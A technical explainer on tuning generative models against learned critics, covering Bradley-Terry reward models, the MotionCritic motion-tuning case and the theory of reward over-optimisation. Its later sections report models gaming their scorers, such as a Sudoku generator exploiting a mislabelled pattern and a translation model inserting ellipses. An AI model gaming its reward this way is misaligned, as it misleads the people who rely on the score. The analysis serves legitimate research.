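# Training a generative model against a learned critic: over-optimisation and the shape of the critic's score

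## Generators, critics and the two uses of a learned score

A generative model, or generator, produces new samples of data such as images, speech, human movement or text. A learned critic, also called a reward model or learned metric, is a second neural network that takes in one sample and returns a single number for its quality. Engineers train the critic on human judgements so that this number predicts the sample's true quality, which usually means the verdict of human raters.

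Human raters are slow and expensive and a critic is cheap to run, so people use critics both to measure finished generators and to train generators to score higher. Such training is now routine for image models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a critic on about five million votes between pairs of images. They tuned two strong image generators on a mix of that critic's score and several checklist-based rewards, then submitted the results to blind votes by real users. One of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose from about 1133 to 1202 on the public Arena leaderboard. But when they optimised a critic's score alone, the score kept rising while the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. Training past that point is called over-optimisation, or often reward hacking.

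### What a generator does

A generator starts from random numbers and turns them into a sample. Diffusion models, the type behind many image and motion generators, do this by removing noise in steps. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, sets out the standard recipe, which begins by running the process backwards. Take a real image $x_0$ and mix it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

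$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the noise level $t$ rises, so $x_t$ ranges from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$, and training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats until an image remains.

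Since the mixing formula is known, one can also solve it for $x_0$ at any step to get a rough estimate of the finished image. A critic is designed to score finished samples, so this estimate makes it possible to use the critic before the last step.

Minimising the squared error trains the generator to produce images that resemble the training set, including its flaws, regardless of whether anyone would like them. The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which continues training the generator from its existing parameters with other data or another loss. Because the generator already produces plausible samples, comparatively few updates can change its output.

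### Learning a score from choices

Most critics learn from comparisons rather than from marks out of ten. Choosing is easier for raters and more robust than rating, according to *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024), which introduced a critic for human movement named MotionCritic. To turn choices into scores, engineers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace back to the ranking of sports teams. If $C(a)$ and $C(b)$ are the critic's scores for two samples, the probability that a rater prefers $a$ is

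$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(C(a) - C(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Training adjusts the critic to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair with winner $x^+$ and loser $x^-$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(C(x^+) - C(x^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose $C(a) = 2$ and $C(b) = 1$. The model predicts that raters choose $a$ about 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose $a$ and 1.31 if the rater chose $b$. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability and losses, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies. Statisticians who fit the model to a fixed list of items add a condition that sets the zero point; *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance,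 requires the scores to sum to zero. A neural critic trained on the plain loss has no such condition, so a negative score does not mean that a sample is bad, and a 5 from one critic is not comparable to a 5 from another.

The difference between two samples' scores measures how reliably people choose one over the other. A gap of 1 means 73% agreement among raters, and a gap of 3 means 95%. The score ranks samples but does not measure the distance between them, so a tiny flaw that everybody notices produces a large gap, while a drastic change of style that splits the raters evenly produces none.

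The spacing of the scores depends partly on the distribution assumed for rater bias. Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every sample has a fixed true value, that every rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between a rater's biases for two samples follows a logistic distribution. Replacing the logistic distribution with a Gaussian gives Thurstone's model, which spaces the scores somewhat differently. Sun and colleagues conclude that a critic only needs to get the order right, because picking the best output depends on nothing else. This is correct for picking, but training by gradients also depends on the spacing. Stretching the scale in some places and squeezing it in others preserves the order and the direction of the gradient at each sample, but it changes the gradient's length, which can change which samples dominate the update.

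A sample in a critic's training set typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with chatbot leaderboards, which use the same model as critics do but have far more data for each item. One leaderboard ranked 130 systems from more than 1.7 million votes, an average of over 26,000 matches per system. One comparison is too little to estimate a separate score for each sample, so the critic has to infer quality from features that many samples share. It can then score samples that no rater saw, and its accuracy on them depends on how much they resemble those in its training set.

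Those features usually come from a large network that others trained for another purpose. *HPSv3++* (2026) gives a short history of image critics, in which ImageReward adapts the image-and-text network BLIP, PickScore adapts a similar network, CLIP, and the later HPSv3 builds on a full vision-language model. Ban and colleagues add a single linear output to the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B.

### The score as a metric and as a loss

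To use a critic as a metric, one draws $N$ samples from a finished generator and averages their scores:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(x_i)$$

The average score stands in for a user study. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) describes learned preference scores as a way to run the study once, train a network on the results, and spare later researchers from recruiting participants. The score's zero point is unknown, but it cancels when comparing two generators scored by the same critic.

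A comparison of mean scores depends on the spacing between scores as well as their order. If one generator produces two images that score 0 and 4, and another produces two that score 1.9 each, the first has the higher mean, 2.0 to 1.9. Replacing every score with its square root keeps all four images in the same order but gives the second generator the higher mean, 1.38 to 1.0. Because the spacing depends on the logistic assumption, a narrow lead in mean score is weak evidence that people would prefer the leader's output.

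To use the critic as a loss, one changes the generator's parameters so as to raise the expected score of its samples:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[C(x)\big]$$

where $p_\theta$ is the distribution of samples that the generator produces with parameters $\theta$. One can follow the gradient of $C$ back through the sample into the generator (backpropagation through the critic), or use the scores alone and make high-scoring samples more probable (policy gradient). The function $C$ is the same as before. But a metric scores samples that came about without regard to it, whereas a loss shapes which samples come about, and any error in the critic that inflates the score becomes something training can move towards.

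The energy of a sample is its score with the sign reversed, $E(x) = -C(x)$. It can be pictured as a landscape over the space of all possible samples, where high-scoring samples lie in valleys and training pushes the generator's output downhill. The term "energy" comes from statistical physics by way of energy-based models, which Chen describes as assigning each sample a probability proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$. Adding a constant to every energy also leaves these probabilities unchanged.

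The analogy is incomplete, however, because Bradley-Terry training compares only the samples in the rated pairs, and nothing in it raises the energy of a sample unlike any of them. Training an energy-based model lowers the energy at real data and also raises it at samples the model itself produces, which prevents spurious low-energy regions from forming elsewhere.

### Measuring how far a generator has moved

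Fine-tuning changes the distribution of a generator's output, and two quantities for comparing distributions turn up throughout the literature. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Draw samples from the tuned generator, ask of each how many times more probable it has become than under the original, and average the logarithm of the answer:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{original}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{tuned}}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{original}}(x)}\right]$$

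The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree. Suppose a generator makes walking and running motions equally often, and is then tuned until 90% of its output is walking. The KL divergence of the tuned generator from the original is 0.37, but with the roles swapped it is 0.51. Because of this asymmetry, Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, counts it as a divergence and not as a true distance. Wu adds that it depends on how probabilities have changed, not on how far apart two samples lie. Many tuning methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the critic's score to keep the generator near its starting point.

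The second quantity, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, compares generated samples with real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. One runs a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal features for each image. One then summarises each set by the mean $m$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of its features and computes

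$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. In plain words, FID asks whether the generated set has the same average features as the real set and varies in the same ways.

FID is computed over a set of samples, so it cannot be used to rank two individual samples. Wu lists four further weaknesses: two different sets can have the same mean and covariance; the estimate from a finite number of samples is biased, at times enough to reverse a ranking of models; image resizing or JPEG compression can shift the result; and FID can disagree with human judgement. FID also measures closeness to the data, while a critic measures preference, so a generator may well get a worse FID for producing output that people like better than the training data.

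### Frozen critics, discriminators and value functions

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train a generator against a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator scores each sample by estimating the probability that it is real rather than generated. Training alternates between one or more updates to the discriminator and a single update to the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each forcing the other to improve.

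The resemblance to a learned critic is close enough to mislead. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator returns

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_{\text{generator}}(x)}$$

The discriminator's correct output depends on the generator's own distribution, so it changes with every generator update, and a discriminator that isn't retrained goes out of date. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator, since the generator may then collapse onto a few outputs. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator outputs one half for every sample and is useless as a measure of quality. A critic of human preference has a fixed target, because people's opinion of a given image does not depend on which generator made it. This is the argument for training the critic once and then freezing its parameters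 while the generator trains. However, the fixed target does not make the critic more accurate on new kinds of samples.

In reinforcement learning, a "critic" is a network that approximates a value function, as Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) explain in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. It predicts how much reward an agent can expect from a given situation, or after a given action. The reward must come from another source, such as a critic of sample quality. A single training run can contain both kinds of critic, and they are easy to confuse in papers that use the same word for either.

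### Quality-Net, an early learned loss

Speech researchers found both the benefits and the problems of a frozen critic early. Speech enhancement removes noise from recordings, and a standard measure of the result is PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), an algorithm that compares the processed recording with the clean original and returns a score between −0.5 and 4.5. PESQ correlates well with listeners' ratings, but it is not fully differentiable, so gradients cannot flow back through it. In *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019) replaced PESQ with Quality-Net, a network that imitates it.

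They worked in two steps. First they computed PESQ for a large set of noisy and already enhanced recordings and trained Quality-Net to reproduce the numbers by ordinary regression. (No Bradley-Terry model enters here, and the scores have a fixed scale.) Then they froze it and attached it to the output of an enhancement model $G$. That model returns a mask of values between 0 and 1, which multiplies the noisy spectrogram $N_u$ of each recording $u$. With $S_u$ for the clean version and scores rescaled so that the best is 1, the new loss was

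$$\sum_u \Big(1 - Q\big(N_u \otimes G(N_u),\, S_u\big)\Big)^2$$

The enhancement model had already trained on the squared difference from clean speech until it stopped improving. Under the Quality-Net loss, its true PESQ rose within a few small-batch updates. The average went from 2.47 to 2.57 on the main test set and from 2.53 to 2.71 on a second collection of recordings, with almost no loss of intelligibility. Fifteen listeners who compared pairs of recordings also preferred the new version by a clear margin.

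With more iterations, the true PESQ score began to fall while Quality-Net's prediction of it kept rising. Fu and colleagues attributed this to Quality-Net never having seen speech like the updated model's output. This is unusually clean evidence because PESQ is a formula, so they could compute the true score at any point and compare it with the prediction. Checking a critic of human taste would have required new ratings each time.

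Later that year, the same group addressed this by retraining the critic instead of freezing it. In *MetricGAN* (2019), Fu, Liao and colleagues updated the critic in every round on the generator's latest outputs. Training alternates between generator and critic, as in a GAN, but the critic learns to predict each generated recording's actual PESQ score instead of giving every generated sample a zero. The critic then only has to be accurate near the generator's current output, because retraining keeps it up to date as that output changes. In their tests, the method averaged 2.13 on PESQ, compared with 2.03 for a conventional loss, and listeners also preferred its results.

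The repair was practical because a single run of an algorithm could produce each new label. When the label is a person's opinion, each round of retraining requires another round of rating, and most practitioners don't retrain the critic. The reinforcement-learning methods now standard for tuning diffusion models rely on a frozen critic, as *HPSv3++* notes, and that critic learned only from samples made before the tuning began.

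## A worked case: tuning a human-motion generator against its critic

A team from Peking University and Huawei trained MotionCritic, froze it, and used it as a loss to tune a human-motion generator. They recorded the critic's score, FID and several other measures every hundred steps, and asked people to compare the results. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* therefore covers the whole process, from the first ratings to the point where the generator starts to produce the wrong actions.

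### What the raters compared

Nearly all the motions came from MDM, a diffusion model that generates a short movement for a requested action such as jumping or drinking. For each request, the team generated four motions from different random noise, each 60 frames (two and a half seconds) long. Ten paid annotators watched the four side by side and picked the most natural one, or answered that all were good or all were bad. Their instructions described faults to look for, such as jitter, sliding feet, impossible poses and hands passing through a leg.

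The annotators did not know which action MDM was supposed to produce. If the request was a jump and one of the four motions was a convincing walk, they could still choose the walk. MotionCritic also cannot judge whether a motion matches the request, because its only input is the motion, given as the rotations of 24 joints and the position of the body in each frame.

People agree closely about naturalness. When all ten annotators answered the same 312 questions, they were unanimous on 82%. In the full dataset, annotators answered "all good" or "all bad" to only 2.3% of questions, and the team left these out. The team turned each remaining MDM question into three pairs, each matching the winner with one of the three motions it beat. This gave 52,563 pairs, 46,740 for training and 5,823 for testing. The three pairs from each question share a winner, so the dataset holds 17,521 separate choices.

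### The critic's accuracy

MotionCritic gave the higher score to the annotators' choice in 85.07% of the test pairs. The best hand-written rule in the comparison, which checks contact between the body and the ground, did so in 71.78%. Part of the critic's lead came from the team splitting the data at random, which put choices by the same annotators in both the training and test sets. When the team retrained the critic with different annotators in each set, its accuracy fell to 80.13%.

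Many of the errors were near-ties. The average gap between the two scores was 4.75 in pairs that the critic ranked correctly and 1.84 in pairs that it ranked wrongly. But the largest wrong gap was 11.73, and for a gap that large the Bradley-Terry model predicts that practically everyone will prefer the motion the annotator rejected. A handful of such errors barely changes the accuracy, but they can do more harm when the critic's score is used in a loss.

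It is uncertain how well the critic transfers to other generators. The team also tested it on 804 motions from FLAME, a text-driven generator, using a different annotator's choices, and reported an accuracy of 81.43%. *PP-Motion* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives 67.66% for MotionCritic on the FLAME motions, although its figure for the MDM motions matches the original and the two teams share a co-author. The FLAME set has 201 groups of four, which make 603 pairs, so the two percentages correspond to 491 and 408 correct answers. The difference is far too large to come from rounding, and its cause is unclear. If the higher figure is right, the critic works almost as well on an unfamiliar generator as on a familiar one, but if the lower one is right, it does no better than the ground-contact rule, which scored 69.82% on FLAME. This matters for tuning because a tuned generator also produces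 motions unlike those in the critic's training set.

Looking natural is also different from being physically possible. Zhao and colleagues put the motions through a physics simulator and measured how much each one had to change before a simulated body could perform it. MotionCritic's scores correlated with this measure of physical plausibility at 0.33 for the MDM motions and 0.15 for the FLAME motions.

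### One iteration of tuning

The generator was an MDM model already trained for 350,000 iterations on HumanAct12, a collection of real human motions covering 12 everyday actions. The team tuned it for 800 more iterations, about 0.23% of the original training. Many of the critic's training pairs came from an MDM model trained on the same collection, so the critic should be most reliable on the kind of motion the generator produced when tuning began.

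Each iteration runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of real motions with their action labels and update the generator on its ordinary training loss.
2. Start from fresh noise and denoise it, without recording gradients, up to a random point between steps 700 and 900 of 1,000.
3. From that point, jump straight to an estimate $x_0'$ of the finished motion in one step, this time recording gradients.
4. Score the estimate with the frozen critic and convert the score into a loss.
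5. Add a KL penalty that compares the estimate with the one from the previous iteration, and update the generator on the sum.

Together, the losses are

$$L = L_{\text{MDM}} + \lambda L_{\text{critic}} + \mu L_{\text{KL}}$$

with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\mu = 1$. The team chose the range from 700 to 900 because the critic's score climbs rapidly there as the noise disappears.

This method backpropagates through the critic, but the gradient passes through a single call to the generator instead of hundreds. It adapts reward feedback learning (ReFL), an image-tuning method that *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes as maximising the reward of an approximate one-step prediction. The published MotionCritic procedure uses the critic's gradient, although *MotionRFT* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) lists it as PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm.

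### A misprint in the critic loss

The formula for converting a score $s$ into a loss appears in the published paper as

$$\phi(s) = -\sigma(\tau - s), \qquad \tau = 12$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. This cannot be what the team ran. A motion that scores −1.64, the average before tuning, has a loss of almost exactly −1, while a motion that scores 12 has a loss of −0.5. Training lowers the loss, so it would push the scores down, and in the experiment they went up. Zhao and colleagues, who reused the loss with a critic of their own, print it with the same sign.

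Deleting the minus sign corrects the direction but leaves another problem. The slope of $\sigma(\tau - s)$ is about 0.000001 at a score of −1.64 and 0.25 at a score of 12. Ordinary motions would get almost no push, and motions already near the threshold would get a push some 200,000 times stronger. The paper's verbal description, in which motions above the threshold stop contributing to the gradient, fits a simpler function better:

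$$\phi(s) = \max(0,\ \tau - s)$$

This loss pushes every motion scoring below 12 equally hard and leaves the rest alone. It is only a reconstruction, so anyone repeating the experiment should take the loss from the team's code. The example command in the repository for *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* runs for 1,200 steps instead of 800, with a critic weight of 0.0001 and a KL weight of 0.05, so it may not reproduce the published results.

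### A KL term without an anchor

The KL penalty compares each output with the previous one, not with the original generator's, so it limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it can move from the original.

Suppose a generator's output is a single number with a standard normal distribution, and every iteration shifts its mean by 0.01. The KL divergence between one iteration and the next is $0.01^2/2 = 0.00005$, so over 800 iterations the penalties add up to only 0.04. By then the mean has moved by 8, and the divergence from the original generator is $8^2/2 = 32$. A generator can therefore change a lot with almost no penalty if it changes slowly. The comparison is also noisy, because each iteration uses new noise and different action labels, so the two outputs would be different motions even if the generator hadn't changed.

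The ordinary training loss in the first step keeps the generator close to its starting point. That loss uses real motions with their labels, and it is the only part of the procedure that favours the requested action over any other natural movement.

### Results by step

The team evaluated the generator on the HumanAct12 test set. Action accuracy is the share of generated motions that a classifier recognises as the requested action, and FID uses features from a motion network instead of Inception. The last column shows how often raters in the user study preferred the tuned generator, then how often they preferred the original. The remaining answers were ties.

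| Step | Critic score | FID | Action accuracy | Tuned vs original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 98% | |
| 200 | 1.79 | 0.14 | 98% | 56% to 39% |
| 300 | 2.35 | 0.14 | 98% | |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 58% to 33% |
| 500 | 2.61 | 0.17 | 98% | |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 72% to 25% |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 75% to 17% |

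Most of the rise in the critic's score happened in the first hundred steps. From there until step 600, the score rose slowly while FID fluctuated and accuracy held steady. Between steps 600 and 700, the score made its largest jump since the start, FID tripled, and the share of motions with the wrong action rose from 2% to 8%. That share reached 12% at step 800.

The critic's score gives no warning of this. It is nearly the same at step 800 as at step 600, 2.73 against 2.78, although the later generator gets the action wrong six times as often. Someone who kept the checkpoint with the highest score would have chosen step 700. (The team itself advises against using the critic as a loss and as the evaluation metric at the same time.)

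To check that the critic was responsible for the higher scores, the team also continued ordinary training for 400 steps without it. The resulting motions scored clearly lower than those from 400 steps of tuning with the critic, so extra training alone does not explain the rise. The comparison used only the critic's score and did not measure human preference.

### What the raters preferred

Five student volunteers, none of whom had annotated the training data, compared motions from steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800. They saw two motions at a time and could rate them as almost the same. They generally preferred the later checkpoint, and step 800 beat every other checkpoint. It won 67% of its comparisons with step 600 and lost 25%.

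The study seems to have used only 36 comparisons for each pair of checkpoints, since every percentage it reports is a multiple of 1/36, to within rounding. Step 800 would then have beaten step 600 by 24 to 9, with three ties. If the comparisons were independent, two equally good generators would produce a margin that wide by chance a little over 1% of the time. The preference for step 800 is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and five students may not represent other viewers.

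The user study also shows that the size of a score gain poorly predicts the size of an improvement. In the first 200 steps, the average score rose by 3.43 points, but raters preferred the result by only 56% to 39%. Between steps 400 and 600, the score rose by just 0.24 points, but raters preferred step 600 by 78% to 17%. From step 600 to step 800, the score fell slightly while the raters' verdict kept improving.

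### More natural, or less faithful?

The raters' preference and the FID column conflict after step 600. The team argues, with good evidence, that this is because FID is a poor measure of naturalness. They sorted 1,190 real motions from HumanAct12 into five groups by critic score and had people compare motions from different groups. The raters' ranking of the groups followed the critic's, but FID's did not. The real motions are also not especially good. In 120 comparisons between a real motion and one generated by MDM, raters preferred the generated motion 62.5% of the time and the real one 15.8% of the time. A generator that avoids the real motions' flaws can therefore get a worse FID.

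That explanation does not cover the fall in action accuracy. A generator that produces a graceful walk when asked for a throw is worse, however reliable FID is. The critic's score does not penalise this swap, because the critic doesn't receive the requested action and the annotators who supplied its training data did not know it. The user study could not detect the swap either, because the team also hid the requested action from those raters. A generator that drifts towards whichever movements look most natural would therefore score well on both.

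Multimodality, the variety among motions generated for the same action, also fits this account. It rose from 2.43 to 3.04 between steps 700 and 800. The team treats higher values as better, and often they are, but the variety within "throw" also rises if some of the motions generated for it turn into other actions.

The accuracy figure also has a weakness. If the classifier learned from recordings like those in HumanAct12, it may fail on motions that show the right action in an unfamiliar and more natural way, and some of the fall from 98% to 88% would then be harmless. Showing raters the requested action and asking whether the motion performs it would separate the classifier's mistakes from real failures, but the study did not include this test.

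The two explanations are compatible, and both are probably true. Raters judged the generator's motion increasingly natural to the end of tuning, so there was no over-optimisation in that narrow sense, but the generator got worse at the task as a whole after step 600. The team cited step 600 to support its conclusion that tuning with MotionCritic does not conflict with the other main metrics. The conclusion holds at that step, where raters clearly preferred the tuned generator and its accuracy had not changed, but not at the two later checkpoints in the same table.

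Tan and colleagues raise the same concern about motion tuning in general, that optimising one aspect may compromise others. Their method sums a reward for matching the text, a reward for resembling the corresponding real motion, a human-preference score and an authenticity score. The first two have a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0.002. The actual imbalance is somewhat smaller than the ratio of the weights, because the first two rewards are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, whereas preference scores can range over tens of points. Even so, a 5-point rise in the preference score would add only 0.01 to the total.

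The MotionCritic tuning results cover one generator, 12 actions and one critic, and the table gives a single value for each step, without error bars. They show that a generator can lose the requested action while still scoring well with both raters and the critic, but they can't establish how often this happens or whether it typically begins around step 700. Zhao and colleagues tuned MDM with a critic they had trained on both human choices and physical plausibility, but stopped after 100 steps. The motions' average error in the simulator fell from 76.06 to 63.33. Their results table omits action accuracy, which was still intact at 100 steps in the MotionCritic run.

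### Capping the score

The critic loss has a threshold of 12. Motions that score above it are dropped from the gradient, so the loss does not push their scores higher. The team chose 12 after comparing several values and found that it was close to the highest score of any real motion in HumanAct12, where the maximum is 12.14 and the average is −2.22. The threshold does not carry over to other critics, and it is not a ceiling for human movement in general, since real motions in another collection, AMASS, score as high as 20.77.

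The team reports that without the cap, tuned generators got inflated scores on a few specific motions, which raised the average while overall performance got worse. They give no figures for these runs, but an average can easily hide the problem. Suppose two motions out of 100 gain 150 points each and the rest stay the same. The average rises by 3 points, almost as much as in the first hundred steps of the real experiment. With the cap, the gradient stops pushing those two motions once they score 12. If they started near −2, they add only about 0.28 to the average, and training has to improve the other motions to raise it further.

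Capping the critic's score at 12 doesn't correct errors in scores below that. The average score in the table never exceeded 3.45, so a natural-looking motion of the wrong action could gain several points without reaching the cap. The team used the cap throughout the 800-step run, including the steps in which the generator stopped producing the requested actions.

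## Why a rising score can come with falling quality

The score that a critic gives a sample $x$ is the sample's true quality plus the critic's error:

$$C(x) = Q(x) + e(x)$$

Training that raises $C$ can raise either term, and we cannot tell from the score alone which one rose. Whether quality rises, stalls or falls depends on how large the errors are and where they occur.

This is easiest to see in best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ samples from an unchanged generator and keeps the one the critic scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation.

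### Independent noise

Suppose the critic's score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring of 100 samples has an expected score of about 3.55. By symmetry, half of that is quality and half is error, so its expected quality is about 1.77. A perfect critic would pick a sample with an expected quality of 2.51. The imperfect critic's score overstates the quality of its pick by 1.77 points on average, but the pick is still far better than the average sample, whose quality is 0. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this overstatement to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to exceed the item's worth.

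Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If quality and error are independent, normal and average zero, the samples that score $c$ have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid C = c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

Doubling the standard deviation of the error cuts quality's share of the score from a half to a fifth. The best of 100 then scores 5.61 but has a quality of only 1.12. Quality still rises with the score on average, however noisy the critic is, so this kind of noise makes optimisation inefficient but cannot make quality fall.

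Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "benign" for the case where quality and error are jointly normal, whether or not they are independent. In this case, if score and quality start out positively correlated, quality keeps rising with the score, even though their correlation among the top-scoring samples shrinks towards zero. A weak correlation among those samples therefore doesn't prove that optimisation is lowering quality.

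### Extrapolation away from the data

In a simple example, training can move the generator's output along one direction, measured by $x$, with $x = 0$ for a typical sample in the critic's training set. True quality is $x - x^2/2$. This curve is almost a straight line near zero, so a critic trained there may extend the line $x$ to samples farther away.

| $x$ | Critic's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
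| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5 |

Quality peaks at $x = 1$, returns to its starting value at $x = 2$, and keeps falling while the score climbs. The critic's error is $x^2/2$, which is only 0.005 at $x = 0.1$, so a test on ordinary samples would hardly detect it. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the critic may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Fu and colleagues attributed the fall in true PESQ under Quality-Net to the same kind of failure.

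Quality starts to fall sooner if the critic overrates an output the generator already produces often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the exact effect of best-of-$n$ on a generator with a few possible outputs and an average quality of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the critic overrates two rare, poor outputs, quality rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as $n$ grows. Quality falls from the start if the critic's largest error is on a common output instead.

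### Rare but very large errors

Errors unrelated to quality can also cause a decline if a few of them are big enough. Suppose quality is standard normal, and a critic scores 999 samples in 1,000 exactly right but adds 10 points to the remaining one at random. It ranks 99.9% of random pairs correctly. The sample it scores highest out of 100 has an expected quality of 2.27, but this falls to 1.37 out of 1,000 and 0.89 out of 3,000, because a large batch usually contains a sample with the 10-point error, which gets the top score whatever its quality.

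With 100,000 samples, quality recovers to about 2.5, because around 100 samples then have the bonus and the critic picks the best of those. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, quality under best-of-$n$ either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This is too general, since quality changes direction twice in this example, even if we bound it by cutting it off at ±5. The theorem does hold if average quality, as a function of the score, changes direction at most once. A search for the best $n$ that relies on a single peak needs that condition.

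Quality recovers in the example because every accidental bonus is the same size. If a still larger error is always possible, quality may never recover. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed errors, meaning those whose probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. The proof assumes that the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. As the required score rises, expected quality then returns to the average of the untuned generator. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, expected quality instead grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

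A KL penalty does not rule out the heavy-tailed failure. Suppose the generator raises the total probability of all samples scoring above some high threshold $t$ to $c/t$. This adds about $c$ or more to the average score. With a threshold of 10,000, changing one sample in 1,000 is enough to add 10 points. As $t$ grows with $c$ fixed, the share of altered samples shrinks and the KL divergence goes to zero, so the generator scores far higher while producing almost the same output as before.

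Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models for language and found little sign of them. Scores for text from a chatbot were roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for extreme inputs, the best score was about 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. That input was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and add only about 0.02 to the average score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so rarer and larger errors could still exist. Still, they conclude that the declines in published experiments more likely come from dependence between error and quality than from heavy tails.

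Such dependence can cause a decline even when every distribution is normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score higher on average ($\mu_c > \mu_w$), but the scores of wrong answers vary more ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). In a small batch, the higher average usually decides the winner. In a large one, the most overrated wrong answer overtakes the best right answer, at roughly

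$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If right answers average one point more and the standard deviations differ by 0.4, the crossover is near $n = 23$. If they differ by 0.25, it is near 3,000. A critic's accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor guide to this difference in spread. Similarly, *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculates that a critic that misranks high-quality outputs looks acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

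### How errors get into a critic

In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022), Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues trace critic errors to three causes: mislabelled groups of examples, features that happen to correlate with quality, and regions without training data. They test each with Sudoku, where a program can check true quality. The generator receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and fills in the rest, and the critic estimates the probability that the completed grid is valid.

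To imitate careless labelling, they trained a critic on a million grids, of which 500 were invalid but labelled valid. All 500 ended in a 7, and no other grid did. The critic was 99.3% accurate on its test set, but it accepted every one of 1,000 random invalid grids ending in 7. After reinforcement learning against this critic, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid. By comparison, 74.7% of grids were valid from an ordinary generator trained to imitate the examples labelled valid, including the 500 false ones.

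A critic can make the same kind of mistake with correct labels. In a second dataset, 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine cells, so checking those cells was almost enough to classify a grid, and the resulting critic was 99.9% accurate. Early in training, most of the generator's grids had no such repetition and scored highly, but 92.8% of these were wrong. Pang and colleagues found a similar shortcut in real translation data, where experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error. A translation model trained against a critic that scored individual words learned to put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its sentences. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training.

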